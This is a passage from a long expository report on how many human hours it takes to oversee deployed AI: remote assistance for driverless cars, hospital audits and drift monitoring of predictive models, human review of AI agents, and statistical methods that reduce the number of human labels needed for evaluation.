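Legal minimums for remote operators do not measure how much work oversight takes. According to a commentary quoted in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because of worries about taxi drivers' jobs, and later relaxed the rule. The change may therefore reflect politics as much as better cars.

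### Growth in miles and growth in places

Whether human work per mile rises or falls depends on two kinds of work. Suppose that a company spends a hours of routine assistance on each mile. In a given month it also spends F hours on testing releases, preparing for new cities and investigating faults, and its fleet drives M miles. Then

**hours per mile = a + F / M**

Waymo's statement about remote requests concerns a, which has plausibly fallen. The second term falls as the fleet grows if F stays the same. For example, engineers had to find the cause of the school bus fault once, whether the fleet had 300 cars or 3,000. But F rises with the number of releases and places. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, a problem that years in Phoenix might not have revealed.

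Waymo's figures for 2026 suggest that the number of cities a driverless service covers can grow faster than the number of rides it provides. In February it served six cities and provided about 400,000 rides a week. By September, according to Infobae, it served more than ten cities and provided over 500,000 rides a week. Rides had increased by about 25% and cities by at least two thirds. If every city needed the same amount of separate testing and investigation, the amount of that work per ride would have risen by about a third. Using Clubic's count of 15 cities, it would have doubled.

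Much of the work for one city probably carries over to the next, and an established city should need less attention than a new one. The public records don't include the hours spent on any of this work. Their only evidence that routine assistance per mile has fallen is Waymo's own statement. They show that new versions and settings created extra work, but not how much. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests for help by city and time of day to plan its staffing. If it published the requests per 1,000 miles for a city's first month and its twelfth, with the time assistants spent on them and the software version in use, outsiders could see how quickly a new city stops needing extra help.

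## Surveys, interviews and cost accounts

Hospitals and driverless car companies seldom publish how many hours they spend on oversight. But US hospitals have answered national surveys about whether they test their models, and a Stanford team counted the hours it spent on one audit.

### Which hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association sends a survey on information technology to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person there who knows most about the subject complete it. Respondents report what share of the hospital's predictive models have been evaluated on its own data for accuracy and for bias, and what share have been evaluated on that data after going into use. The possible answers range from all models to none, or "don't know". Predictive models include ordinary statistical risk scores as well as machine learning.

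Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 responses to a 2023 survey of hospitals in *Health Affairs*. The response rate was about 58%. About 65% of hospitals had predictive models, according to a summary from the University of Minnesota. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals with models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

In 2024 the response rate was 51.5%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, among hospitals with models, 66% had tested most or all of them for accuracy, 53% had tested most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after launch. A third of these hospitals did none of the three for most of their models. Testing for bias seems to have become more common, but different hospitals answered in the two years, and the later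 study also counts hospitals whose models are separate from the patient record system.

Local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins, members of larger systems and hospitals that build their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In the 2024 survey, among hospitals with models built into the record system, 76% of those in multihospital systems had tested most or all of them for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. A system can test a model once and share the result among its members, so each member may do less work despite the higher testing rates.

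The results also depend on the cutoff analysts choose. About 82% of hospitals had tested at least a few models for accuracy in 2024, while only about 3% said they had tested none. Another 15% didn't know, which may be partly because responsibility is spread out. Three quarters of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating models, most often a special committee or department heads.

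A hospital that answered "yes" in the survey may have done little testing. KFF Health News reported in January 2025 that Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an algorithm used in its clinical care. He and the hospitals could both be right, because the survey doesn't cover how many patients a hospital used or how often it repeated the test. It only gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy. A hospital that checked 50 patients once could give the same answer as one that checks 5,000 every quarter.

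Everson and colleagues also examined how hospitals' evaluation of predictive models related to their use of generative AI. Among hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did only one kind, 61% already used it. Thorough testing may slow adoption, or cautious hospitals may test more and adopt it later. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't cover staff hours.

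### What early adopters do

Interviews and observation capture some of the work that such surveys miss. Drawing on a continuing ethnographic study of hospitals that follow FDA rules, Raz and colleagues describe physicians who act as the AI's "QA testers" (quality assurance), learning where a program is good enough and where its default settings cause too many alerts. Makers also appoint "champions" among the staff to help adapt the product. If doctors do this work between patients, its cost is unlikely to appear in any AI budget.

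Raz and colleagues found that teams adopted a tool more readily when the work already followed a formal protocol, as with programs that alert staff to strokes on scans. Where staff worked more informally, they left some features unused, such as a chat function that would have recorded consultations between clinicians. A hospital that uses fewer features gets less from the product but may have less to oversee.

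Their article is a perspective piece and gives no count of hospitals or interviews, so these observations are best read as informed impressions. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* cites other interviews, which identified three kinds of arrangement for evaluating AI at academic medical centres: well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. A centre's resources influenced which kind it had. These centres were teaching hospitals, which probably have more specialists to call on than a small rural hospital does.

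### 115 hours at Stanford

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited two models that predict which patients are likely to die within a year, so that doctors can discuss those patients' wishes for care. Epic, which makes patient record software, supplied one model, and Stanford built the other. The team tested Epic's model in three settings and Stanford's in two of them. The audits took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months, or about three hours a week.

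The team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have taken another year or two. An answer of "no" counted as a positive label. The team encouraged replies with bags of chocolates.

| Setting | Clinicians who answered | Answers | Cases in the test of Epic's model | Cases in the test of Stanford's model |
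|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 70 | 344 | 338 | not tested |
| Inpatient oncology | 2 | 225 | 150 | 114 |
| Hospital medicine | 18 | 413 | 305 | 225 |

If each answer took a minute, all 982 would have taken about 16 hours. The team had to drop many answers because it could not match them with both a prediction and the patient's details. In hospital medicine, only 225 of 413 answers were usable for Stanford's model.

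The model that Stanford had bought was harder to test because the team could not retrieve Epic's past daily predictions, so it used predictions from a single day. In oncology, the predictions were from June 14, 2021, while the doctors answered between August 2021 and March 2022. A patient's condition could change a great deal in that time, which may have made Epic's model look worse than it was. Such obstacles may also help explain why hospitals that build their own models test them more. Ten clinicians who saw the results most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers to routine audits of this kind.

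The audit was also small. In primary care, Epic's model flagged 25 of the 68 patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors, a sensitivity of 37% (confidence interval 26% to 49%). By the formula used earlier for the hospital alert, a margin of 5 points would require 358 such patients, or about 1,800 patients in total, more than five times as many as the team had. The team chose its sample sizes to check whether predicted risks were right on average, which takes fewer cases.

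In oncology, Epic's model flagged none of 13 positive cases among Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other". If its sensitivity for this group were 27%, the same as overall, it would miss all 13 by chance about 2% of the time. But the team looked at many subgroups, and some patients were counted more than once because they returned to hospital. The result is a good reason to collect more cases, which would add to the 115 hours.

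### Fifty models

The audit's single total works out to 57.5 hours per model, 38 per setting or 23 per test. These rates imply very different costs for a hospital with more models. The table applies them to a hospital with 50 models, assuming that a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year and costs $100 an hour.

| Assumption | Hours per year | Full-time staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
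| 23 hours per test, each model in one setting | 1,150 | 0.6 | $115,000 |
| 57.5 hours per model, one audit a year | 2,875 | 1.6 | $287,500 |
| 57.5 hours for the first audit, then three repeats a year at a quarter of the work | 5,031 | 2.8 | $503,000 |
| 23 hours per test, each model in five settings | 5,750 | 3.2 | $575,000 |
| 57.5 hours per model, four audits a year | 11,500 | 6.4 | $1,150,000 |

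The highest figure is ten times the lowest, although all five come from the same 115 hours. To find out which is most accurate, a hospital would have to record the hours for a second audit of the same model, an audit of that model at another site, and an audit of another model by the same team. A repeat should take fewer hours because the staff would already have the code and know where the data are, but they would have to redo some of that work if the maker had changed the inputs.

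Sharing work across models may save less than the Stanford audit suggests, because each outcome that models predict needs its own labels. Both models in the audit predicted death, so one answer from a doctor could be used to test both, but a hospital's 50 models might also predict falls, infections and missed appointments. The national survey doesn't settle the question either, because a hospital with 50 models and one with two can both answer "most".

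The audit's eight-month length may be a bigger obstacle than the hours of work it requires, because the maker of the hypothetical hospital's alert would release at least two new versions in that time.

### A 20% rise in the cost of care

Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and a co-author of the audit, asked KFF Health News, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" The 20% is hypothetical, and audits alone could hardly raise costs that much. For a hospital that spends $500 million a year, 20% would be $100 million, while the most expensive row of the table comes to about 0.2% of spending.

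Live supervision can take far more time than audits. Suppose the invented hospital's alert has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Each month it would correctly warn of 400 deteriorating patients and give 1,900 false alarms. If a nurse spends five minutes on each warning, that is 2,300 hours a year for one model, as much as auditing 40 models once at 57.5 hours each. Some of this time is well spent because 400 of the warnings each month are correct, and nurses would have checked some of these patients anyway. Software licences, computing and staff training would add to the cost.

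Other accounts in the KFF article suggest that the audit's 115 hours may be low for harder products. Comparing six early warning systems at Yale took a supercomputer several days, according to Dana Edelson, whose company supplied one of the six. At Mass General Brigham, a program for finding research on DNA variants gave different answers when staff asked the same question several times in a short period. Testers of such a program have to run each case repeatedly and judge the answers. Several experts suggested that one AI system could monitor another while a person watched both, but acknowledged that this would cost still more, and Shah asked how many more people would be needed.

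### People who review AI agents

Companies that use AI agents also rely heavily on people to check the results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Its abstract states that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". This figure comes from only 31 respondents, 23 of whom chose human checking from a list that allowed several answers, so it shows that most of them used human checking, not that it was their main method. About half also used a language model as a judge. Even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and these respondents came largely from conferences, an online course and the researchers' professional networks between July and October 2025.

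A larger group of 60 answered a question about autonomy. In 68% of their systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. The interviews suggest that teams chose these limits to keep the agents reliable. Some also kept old language models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent's workflow. An update can therefore create work even when the new model is better, and a team that postpones that work has two versions to maintain.

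How much a person has to review depends on how well a system can tell which of its outputs are doubtful. All of the interviewed teams that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review, and some sent low-confidence answers to experts along with a random sample of the rest. If reviewers choose outputs at random and correct every error they see, then

**share to review = 1 − permitted error rate / agent's error rate**

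If an agent is wrong 10% of the time, people have to review a random 80% of its outputs to bring errors down to 2%. If its confidence scores ranked every wrong answer below every right one, they would only have to review the lowest 8%. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of human work. An update can also worsen the ranking, and a company that kept reviewing the same share would then let more errors through without noticing.

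On long tasks, the timing of a person's checks also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, the error would occur at about step 9 and the failure would become visible more than 30 steps later. A person who checked at step 10 might catch the error before the agents built on it, while one who saw only the final answer would have to search the whole run.

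In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. A reviewer could have used that evidence, but only by reading the record closely. Wang and colleagues had a language model do this reading, so some of the judgements may be wrong. They left out seven of the longest records, and their budget ran out before they had covered the rest.

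## Tests of automated checks

People can read only some of a system's cases, but an automated check can easily examine every input and output without a person judging each one. Most such checks need no labels, so they can run on the day a patient arrives instead of waiting for the outcome. They give only indirect evidence, because they do not show whether the model's answers were right.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

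One common check compares recent inputs with a reference sample from a time when the model worked well. Suppose a hospital compares 200 patients from last year with 200 from this week, and their average ages differ by three years. To see whether chance could explain this, the program pools all 400 patients, splits them at random into two groups of 200 and records the difference in average age. It does this 999 times. If four of the random splits give a difference of three years or more, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 999), or 0.005, and the program raises an alarm.

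For scans, a neural network reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers, and the test compares the lists. The same method works on a model's outputs. But an update can change the outputs even if the patients stay the same, so staff need a new reference sample for each version. They can usually produce one by running the new version on stored inputs.

### A control chart

A single comparison can miss a small change that lasts. A *control chart* tracks a figure over time, and the CUSUM chart (for "cumulative sum"), which dates from 1954, adds up small deviations until they become hard to explain by chance. For a figure x that might rise, the rule is

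**new total = max(0, old total + x − target − allowance)**

The program raises an alarm when the total exceeds a chosen limit. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the total never falls below zero, so good results in one month cannot offset bad results in a later one.

The hospital's alert normally flags 23% of admissions. Suppose the weekly figure has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and staff choose an allowance of 0.5 points and a limit of 4. From week 4, a change in how the laboratory reports a blood test raises the figure by about a point.

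| Week | Admissions with a warning | Deviation from 23.5% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 23.9% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 22.8% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 24.2% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 24.6% | +1.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 23.7% | +0.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 24.9% | +1.4 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 24.4% | +0.9 | 4.3 (alarm) |

Every week is less than 2 points above normal, so a rule that flags only extreme weeks would have missed the change. Staff need a second chart to detect a fall.

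### False alarms and delay

With a lower limit, the chart detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. The table shows the chart's averages, assuming the weekly figures are independent and normally distributed.

| Limit | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 years | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 18 years | 10 weeks |

Hospitals have many figures to watch, so false alarms can become a burden even though one in six years is not. If a program tests 200 inputs every day and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it will give an average of two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. At half an hour each, staff would spend 365 hours a year investigating them, more than three times the 115 hours the Stanford audit took. If the hospital ran the same tests separately for 20 patient groups, it would get an average of 40 false alarms a day.

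Staff could make each test stricter. With a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, the 200 tests would give one false alarm every 100 days. But each test would need about 2.2 times as many patients to detect the same change, by the approximation used earlier for updates. Staff could also run one combined test on all the inputs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would give about four false alarms a year, but after an alarm someone would have to work out which of the 200 inputs changed.

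### Unfamiliar patients and estimated accuracy

Other checks apply to one case at a time. A detector of unfamiliar cases measures how much a patient differs from those in the training data, often allowing for how the measurements normally vary together. For example, a heart rate of 130 is less unusual with a high fever than with a normal temperature. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program can withhold the model's answer and refer the patient to a clinician.

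Because unfamiliar patients are rare, most referrals may be unnecessary. Suppose that 20 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly admissions are unlike the training data, and the detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. Clinicians would receive about 118 referrals a month, of which 18 would be for unfamiliar patients.

A program can also estimate a model's accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is 95% confident in 60 answers and 70% confident in 40, it should get 57 + 28, or 85, of the 100 right. If harder cases arrive and the proportions reverse, the estimate falls to 80. This works only if the confidence remains accurate. If a new scanner makes the model wrong more often without making it less confident, the estimate will be too high. Another method is to run a second model on the same cases and count disagreements, but this misses any mistakes the two models share.

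### Changes that leave the inputs alone

When a new treatment lowers patients' risk but leaves their readings unchanged, the model receives the same inputs and gives the same warnings with the same confidence. A check that uses only these data is equally likely to raise an alarm before and after the change. If its daily false-alarm rate is 1%, its chance of detecting the change on any day is also 1%.

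A better algorithm cannot solve this, because the change does not appear in the data. Staff need labels, or an assumption that links the change to something the program can measure. They can also use what they know about the hospital, for example by ordering a labelled test whenever doctors adopt a new treatment.

### When a useful alert looks wrong

Labels can also mislead because a useful alert may prevent the event it predicts. In the invented hospital, 500 patients a month would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the alert flags 400 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. If nurses prevent half of those 400 events, the records show 300 deteriorations, of which 200 were flagged, so the sensitivity appears to be 67%. If nurses prevent 90%, it appears to be 29%. If nurses became better at preventing deterioration, a control chart based on these records would therefore raise an alarm even though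 the alert had not become less accurate.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study this problem for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high risk may arrange a follow-up appointment, which can prevent the return. They compare three ways to correct for this:

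- **Random treatment.** The hospital decides partly at random who gets an appointment, with known probabilities. If a patient had a 1 in 4 chance of no appointment and did not get one, the analysis counts that patient's outcome four times, to stand in for similar patients who did.
- **Estimated probabilities.** Doctors decide as usual, and analysts estimate each patient's chance of an appointment from the records. This requires a study of doctors' habits before monitoring starts. It fails if doctors act on information that nobody recorded, or if some kinds of patient always get an appointment.
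- **A check for overconfident predictions.** The model predicts one risk with an appointment and another without. Analysts compare the prediction for the treatment that the patient received with the outcome, and look for groups in which the predictions were too extreme. This needs no weighting, but if doctors choose the treatment, it still assumes that the records contain everything relevant to their choice.

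Random treatment might be acceptable for follow-up appointments, but hardly for a patient who may be about to go into cardiac arrest.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment, and shows that this can work even though such patients are mostly low-risk. Analysts have to compare predicted with observed risk among patients with similar predictions, instead of calculating one overall accuracy. The method also requires either that doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or that any unrecorded influence distorts the results by the same amount throughout.

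In their 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues tested the methods in 12 simulated settings in which the model gets worse after 500 patients. They set each method to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. Monitoring without correction was sometimes the fastest method and sometimes one of the slowest. Of the corrected methods, the check for overconfident predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the decline. Randomizing treatment sped up detection in only some settings. Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence check with ordinary treatment decisions a reasonable choice for this model. The hospital would then need neither the randomization nor the preliminary study.

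Doctors' trust in the model can also delay the detection of a decline in its performance. In one of the 2022 simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model got worse mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than it did when doctors trusted the model less, because few of those patients remained untreated. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals could withhold the model's advice for some patients at random where this is ethical.

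Retraining also delayed or prevented alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later with a retrained model than with a locked one. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining gave an alarm, since the model had often adapted before the chart could detect a problem. The method also gave an alarm for a real locked model, which predicts nausea after surgery, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

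### Chest X-rays at the start of the pandemic

The pandemic also tested checks that use no labels. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, using both the images and the outputs of a model that detects 14 findings. The check detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay, although the model's average AUC hardly changed.

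This could mean the alarm was unnecessary, at least for the model's average performance. But the labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such programs too. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them.

The same study artificially changed the mix of patients in samples of 4,000 images. The check detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. For men, it took 40%, and with samples of 500 images the check did not detect even the largest change they tried. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a check works equally well for every group. A small hospital may also wait a long time for a result, because a department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

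### Alarms about harmless changes

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, published in October 2026, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues distinguish changes in the data from harm to the model's performance. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as by adding blur or noise, and gave them to two publicly available models. One check monitored the numbers inside each model just before its final layer, and the other monitored the model's outputs. Across both models, the internal check raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the output check for 52%. On unaltered images, each check gave one or two false alarms in 30 tests per model.

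The higher rate does not make the internal check better. The researchers also altered the internal numbers in ways that the final layer ignores, which left every output unchanged. The internal check raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output check in none. Both models were less accurate than the study had required in advance, but two more accurate models gave the same result. The image changes also improved calibration in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration.

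How well a check predicted harm depended on the kind of harm. The change in the model's average predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score worsened, with less than half the error of a simple guess based on other alterations. Its error in predicting the loss of AUC was 63% larger than that of the guess, and a signal from inside the model predicted that loss best. A program trained to predict the model's error on each image explained only 6% to 8% of the variation. Badea and colleagues suggest that a change inside the model might lead staff to inspect the scanner or the image processing, while a sign of harm might justify human review or a return to an earlier version.

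### Who answers the alarms

Hospitals and companies can already buy many of these checks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft include them in their cloud services, and free versions exist. Published evidence of how well they work in practice is more limited. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers, websites and other sources. About 53% tested their ideas in a laboratory or on small examples, 24% proposed a method or product without a proper evaluation, and 13% reported an evaluation in industry. The review left out papers that only present a new detection method, and including them would probably have lowered the share tested in industry. These figures count publications, and a company may use a check for years without publishing anything about it.

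The checks also need people to run them. Naveed and colleagues found that 13 of the sources listed manual effort as a limitation, including setting alarm thresholds, reading reports and labelling data. Only one listed preventing alert fatigue as a goal. Engineers in several other studies called monitoring tedious because they had to install the checks, diagnose problems and maintain the system. Diagnosis is especially hard to automate. Kore and colleagues write that no trustworthy algorithm yet explains what caused a drift, so a person has to find out. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital's clinical safety officers watch for drift while a senior radiologist audits diagnoses. If nearly every alarm is false, these officers may become less attentive, as people do when they search for rare targets.

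The checks take little computing time for a model of this kind. In Badea and colleagues' study, the slowest took about 6 milliseconds for 200 images after the model had processed them. But neither that study nor Kore and colleagues' measured staff hours, so we cannot tell from their results whether the checks save work overall.

A rough calculation suggests that whether an automated check saves work depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose the hospital tests its alert on labelled cases every month, at 23 hours a test, the rate from the Stanford audit. That takes 276 hours a year. With an automated check, it does a labelled test only after each quarterly update, which takes 92 hours a year, and spends another 80 hours a year adjusting the check to the new versions. A combined daily test gives about four false alarms a year, at five hours each, which brings the total to 192 hours.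 With 200 separate tests at a 1% false-alarm rate, the total is 537 hours, almost twice the work of the monthly tests. Genuine alarms would add to both totals for the automated check.

In the first case, the hospital would save 84 hours by doing eight fewer labelled tests a year. Unlike those tests, the automated check cannot reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so the hospital might take up to three months to discover such a change, instead of one month.

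## Tests of cheaper measurements

An automated check can show a hospital when to run a labelled test, but people still have to produce the labels. Several methods can reduce the number of labels they need to produce. A program can grade most of the cases, staff can concentrate on the most informative cases, a quick outcome can replace a slow one, and a simulator can produce dangers that are rare on the road.

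### Correcting a machine grader

Suppose the invented hospital also uses a program to summarize patients' records and wants to know how often a summary contains a serious error. A doctor needs ten minutes to check one summary against the record. A second AI model can grade all the summaries at little cost, but it makes mistakes, so its estimate of the error rate may be wrong however many summaries it grades.

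Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small number of human labels to correct the machine's average. The grader marks a large number of cases, N, and people label a separate random sample of n cases, which the grader marks too. Then

**estimate = average of f over the N cases + average of (Y − f) over the n labelled cases**

Here Y is 1 if a doctor finds a serious error and 0 otherwise, and f is the grader's verdict, coded the same way. If the grader reports errors in 12% of the N summaries, and its error rate in the labelled sample is 3 percentage points higher than the doctors', the estimate is 9%. Survey statisticians have long used this correction, which they call the "difference estimator". It assumes nothing about how good the grader is, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the same kind of cases as the N summaries, and the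 grader must not have learned from their labels.

The quality of the grader does affect how many labels the hospital needs, because the variance of the estimate is about

**Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n**

With labels alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. When N is very large, the first term is close to zero, so using the grader reduces the number of labels needed if Y − f varies less than Y.

If 10% of summaries contain an error, Var(Y) is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Suppose the grader disagrees with the doctors on 5% of summaries and misses as many errors as it falsely reports. Var(Y − f) is then 0.05, so the hospital needs 44% fewer labels. For a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs 480 labels instead of 864, or 80 hours of doctors' time instead of 144. If the grader has only one month's 10,000 summaries to mark, the number of labels rises to about 526.

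Now suppose that an update reduces the program's error rate to 2%. Var(Y) falls to about 0.02, but if the grader still disagrees with the doctors on 5% of summaries, Var(Y − f) stays at about 0.05. The hospital would then need about two and a half times as many labels with the grader as without it. Most of the disagreements must now be false alarms, because the grader can miss errors in at most 2% of summaries.

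### Giving the grader less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight, λ:

**estimate = average of Y over n + λ × (average of f over N − average of f over n)**

With λ = 1 this is the plain estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The best weight is

**λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]**

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the grader is biased. With the best weight and a very large N, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction equal to ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels.

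The table gives the labels needed in the two examples. In both, the grader misses a quarter of the errors. In the second, its other disagreements are false alarms.

| Method | 10% of summaries wrong, margin of 2 points | 2% of summaries wrong, margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' labels alone | 864 | 753 |
| Plain estimator | 480 | 1,859 |
| Weighted estimator | 414 | 623 |

The best weight in the last column is only about 0.24, and the saving is 17%. In practice analysts estimate the weight from the labelled cases, so the method is guaranteed to do no worse than labels alone only when samples are large. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating the rate of deforestation in the Amazon from 1,596 satellite observations. When they had labels for a large part of the data, the plain estimator did worse than labels alone, and the weighted estimator did better than both.

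### A grader no better than the system it grades

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Their theorem applies to unbiased estimation methods that use right-or-wrong scores and labels for a random sample of cases. If the grader's verdicts agree with the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the tested system is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5. This means the grader can save at most half of the labels, however many cases it marks.

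When the program's error rate is 10%, the limit does not apply to the hospital's grader, because the grader agrees with the doctors on 95% of summaries and the program is right on only 90%. The weighted estimator could therefore save 52%. At a 2% error rate the limit applies, and even a much better grader, which caught every error and raised only one false alarm per real error, would save just 49%. In general, a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the tested system can at best reduce the labels needed to a quarter.

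High agreement with doctors doesn't guarantee any saving. If 2% of summaries are wrong, a grader that flags a random 2% as wrong agrees with the doctors 96% of the time and gets the error rate right on average, but its verdicts don't help identify which summaries are wrong.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings in labels on two public tests of language models, MMLU and MT-Bench. When the grader gave right-or-wrong verdicts, it could save more than half of the labels only if it was one of the leading models of the time and was grading a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader state a probability instead helped somewhat. The earlier studies they review rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%, which corresponds to needing a third fewer labels. The models in these calculations are now old, but the theorem depends on how the grader compares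 with the system being tested, and a new release is often better than the models available to grade it.

The limit matters less when an answer is easier to judge than to produce. For example, a grader that reads a patient's whole record after discharge has information the hospital's alert did not have when it gave its warning.

A maker that skips human labels altogether can rank versions of its product in the wrong order. Suppose its old model is right on 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the maker treats all 1,000 answers as the truth. One new version corrects 50 of the old errors and another corrects 100, and neither adds any. Measured against the old answers, the first scores 950 and the second 900, because every correction counts as a mistake. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations that use AI graders still treat the graders' verdicts as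 true or apply only rough corrections.

A grader's bias can also depend on the system it grades, so a correction measured on one version may be wrong for the next. The maker therefore needs some new human labels after every update. Using the grader makes each test smaller but doesn't reduce the number of tests.

### Choosing which cases to label

The hospital can save more by choosing which summaries the doctors check. In *stratified sampling*, testers divide cases into groups called strata and sample each separately. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends forming the strata from predictions of how well the model will do on each case, and normally sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. If those predictions are well calibrated, testers can gain more by taking extra cases from the strata with the most uncertain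 results.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 summaries are wrong. The grader reports 600 summaries, 150 of which are wrong, and passes the other 9,400, of which 50 are wrong. The best split for a margin of 1 point is for doctors to check 94 of the reported summaries and 248 of the others. Each reported summary they check then stands for 6.4 summaries, and each of the others for 38. If they find 24 errors in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is

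**(24 × 6.4 + 1 × 38) / 10,000 = 1.9%**

Without the weights, 25 errors in 342 summaries would suggest an error rate of 7.3%.

These 342 labels give about the same precision as 753 random ones, a reduction of 55%. When the doctors checked a random sample, using the same grader reduced the number of labels needed by 17%. The limit of one half doesn't apply here because the labelled cases aren't a simple random sample. But the estimate depends heavily on the few errors the grader missed. One more error among the 248 would raise the estimate by 0.4 points. The hospital would also need a rough idea of the error rates beforehand to choose the split.

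*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) applies the same idea to individual cases. Each case has a probability, π, of being labelled by people, which is higher when the model is less certain. The estimate starts with the average of the model's predictions, f, over all cases. It then adds up (Y − f)/π for the labelled cases, where Y is the human label, and divides that sum by the total number of cases. If a labelled case had a 1 in 50 chance of being chosen, its correction therefore counts 50 times. The paper reports that the method matched the accuracy of existing methods with far fewer labels on data from opinion research, the census and protein research.

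Every case must have some chance of selection, or staff would never find the model's confident mistakes. But a confident mistake with a small chance of selection gets a very large weight if selected, which makes the estimate unstable. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can lead to wide confidence intervals. It proposes mixing active with uniform sampling to limit this problem. A new scanner or a retrained model could make the scores poor just when the hospital most needs a reliable test.

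In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address the same weakness by learning from data how strongly an item's chance of being labeled should depend on its uncertainty score. One of their examples compares demographic groups using images of breast cancer tissue.

Hospitals may also have several models that could predict a label, some cheaper and some more accurate. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses, within one budget, which models to run on each case and the probability that a clinician reviews it. In three healthcare monitoring tasks and on artificial data, at budgets where the choice of models mattered, its confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those from active sampling with a single model. Narrowing an interval that much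 with ordinary random sampling would take about 1.2 to 2.8 times as many labels. At other budgets, the method did about as well as the better of the existing ones. It needs an initial set of fully labelled cases, which could use up much of the saving if the hospital had to collect a new set after each update.

### More labels for rare groups

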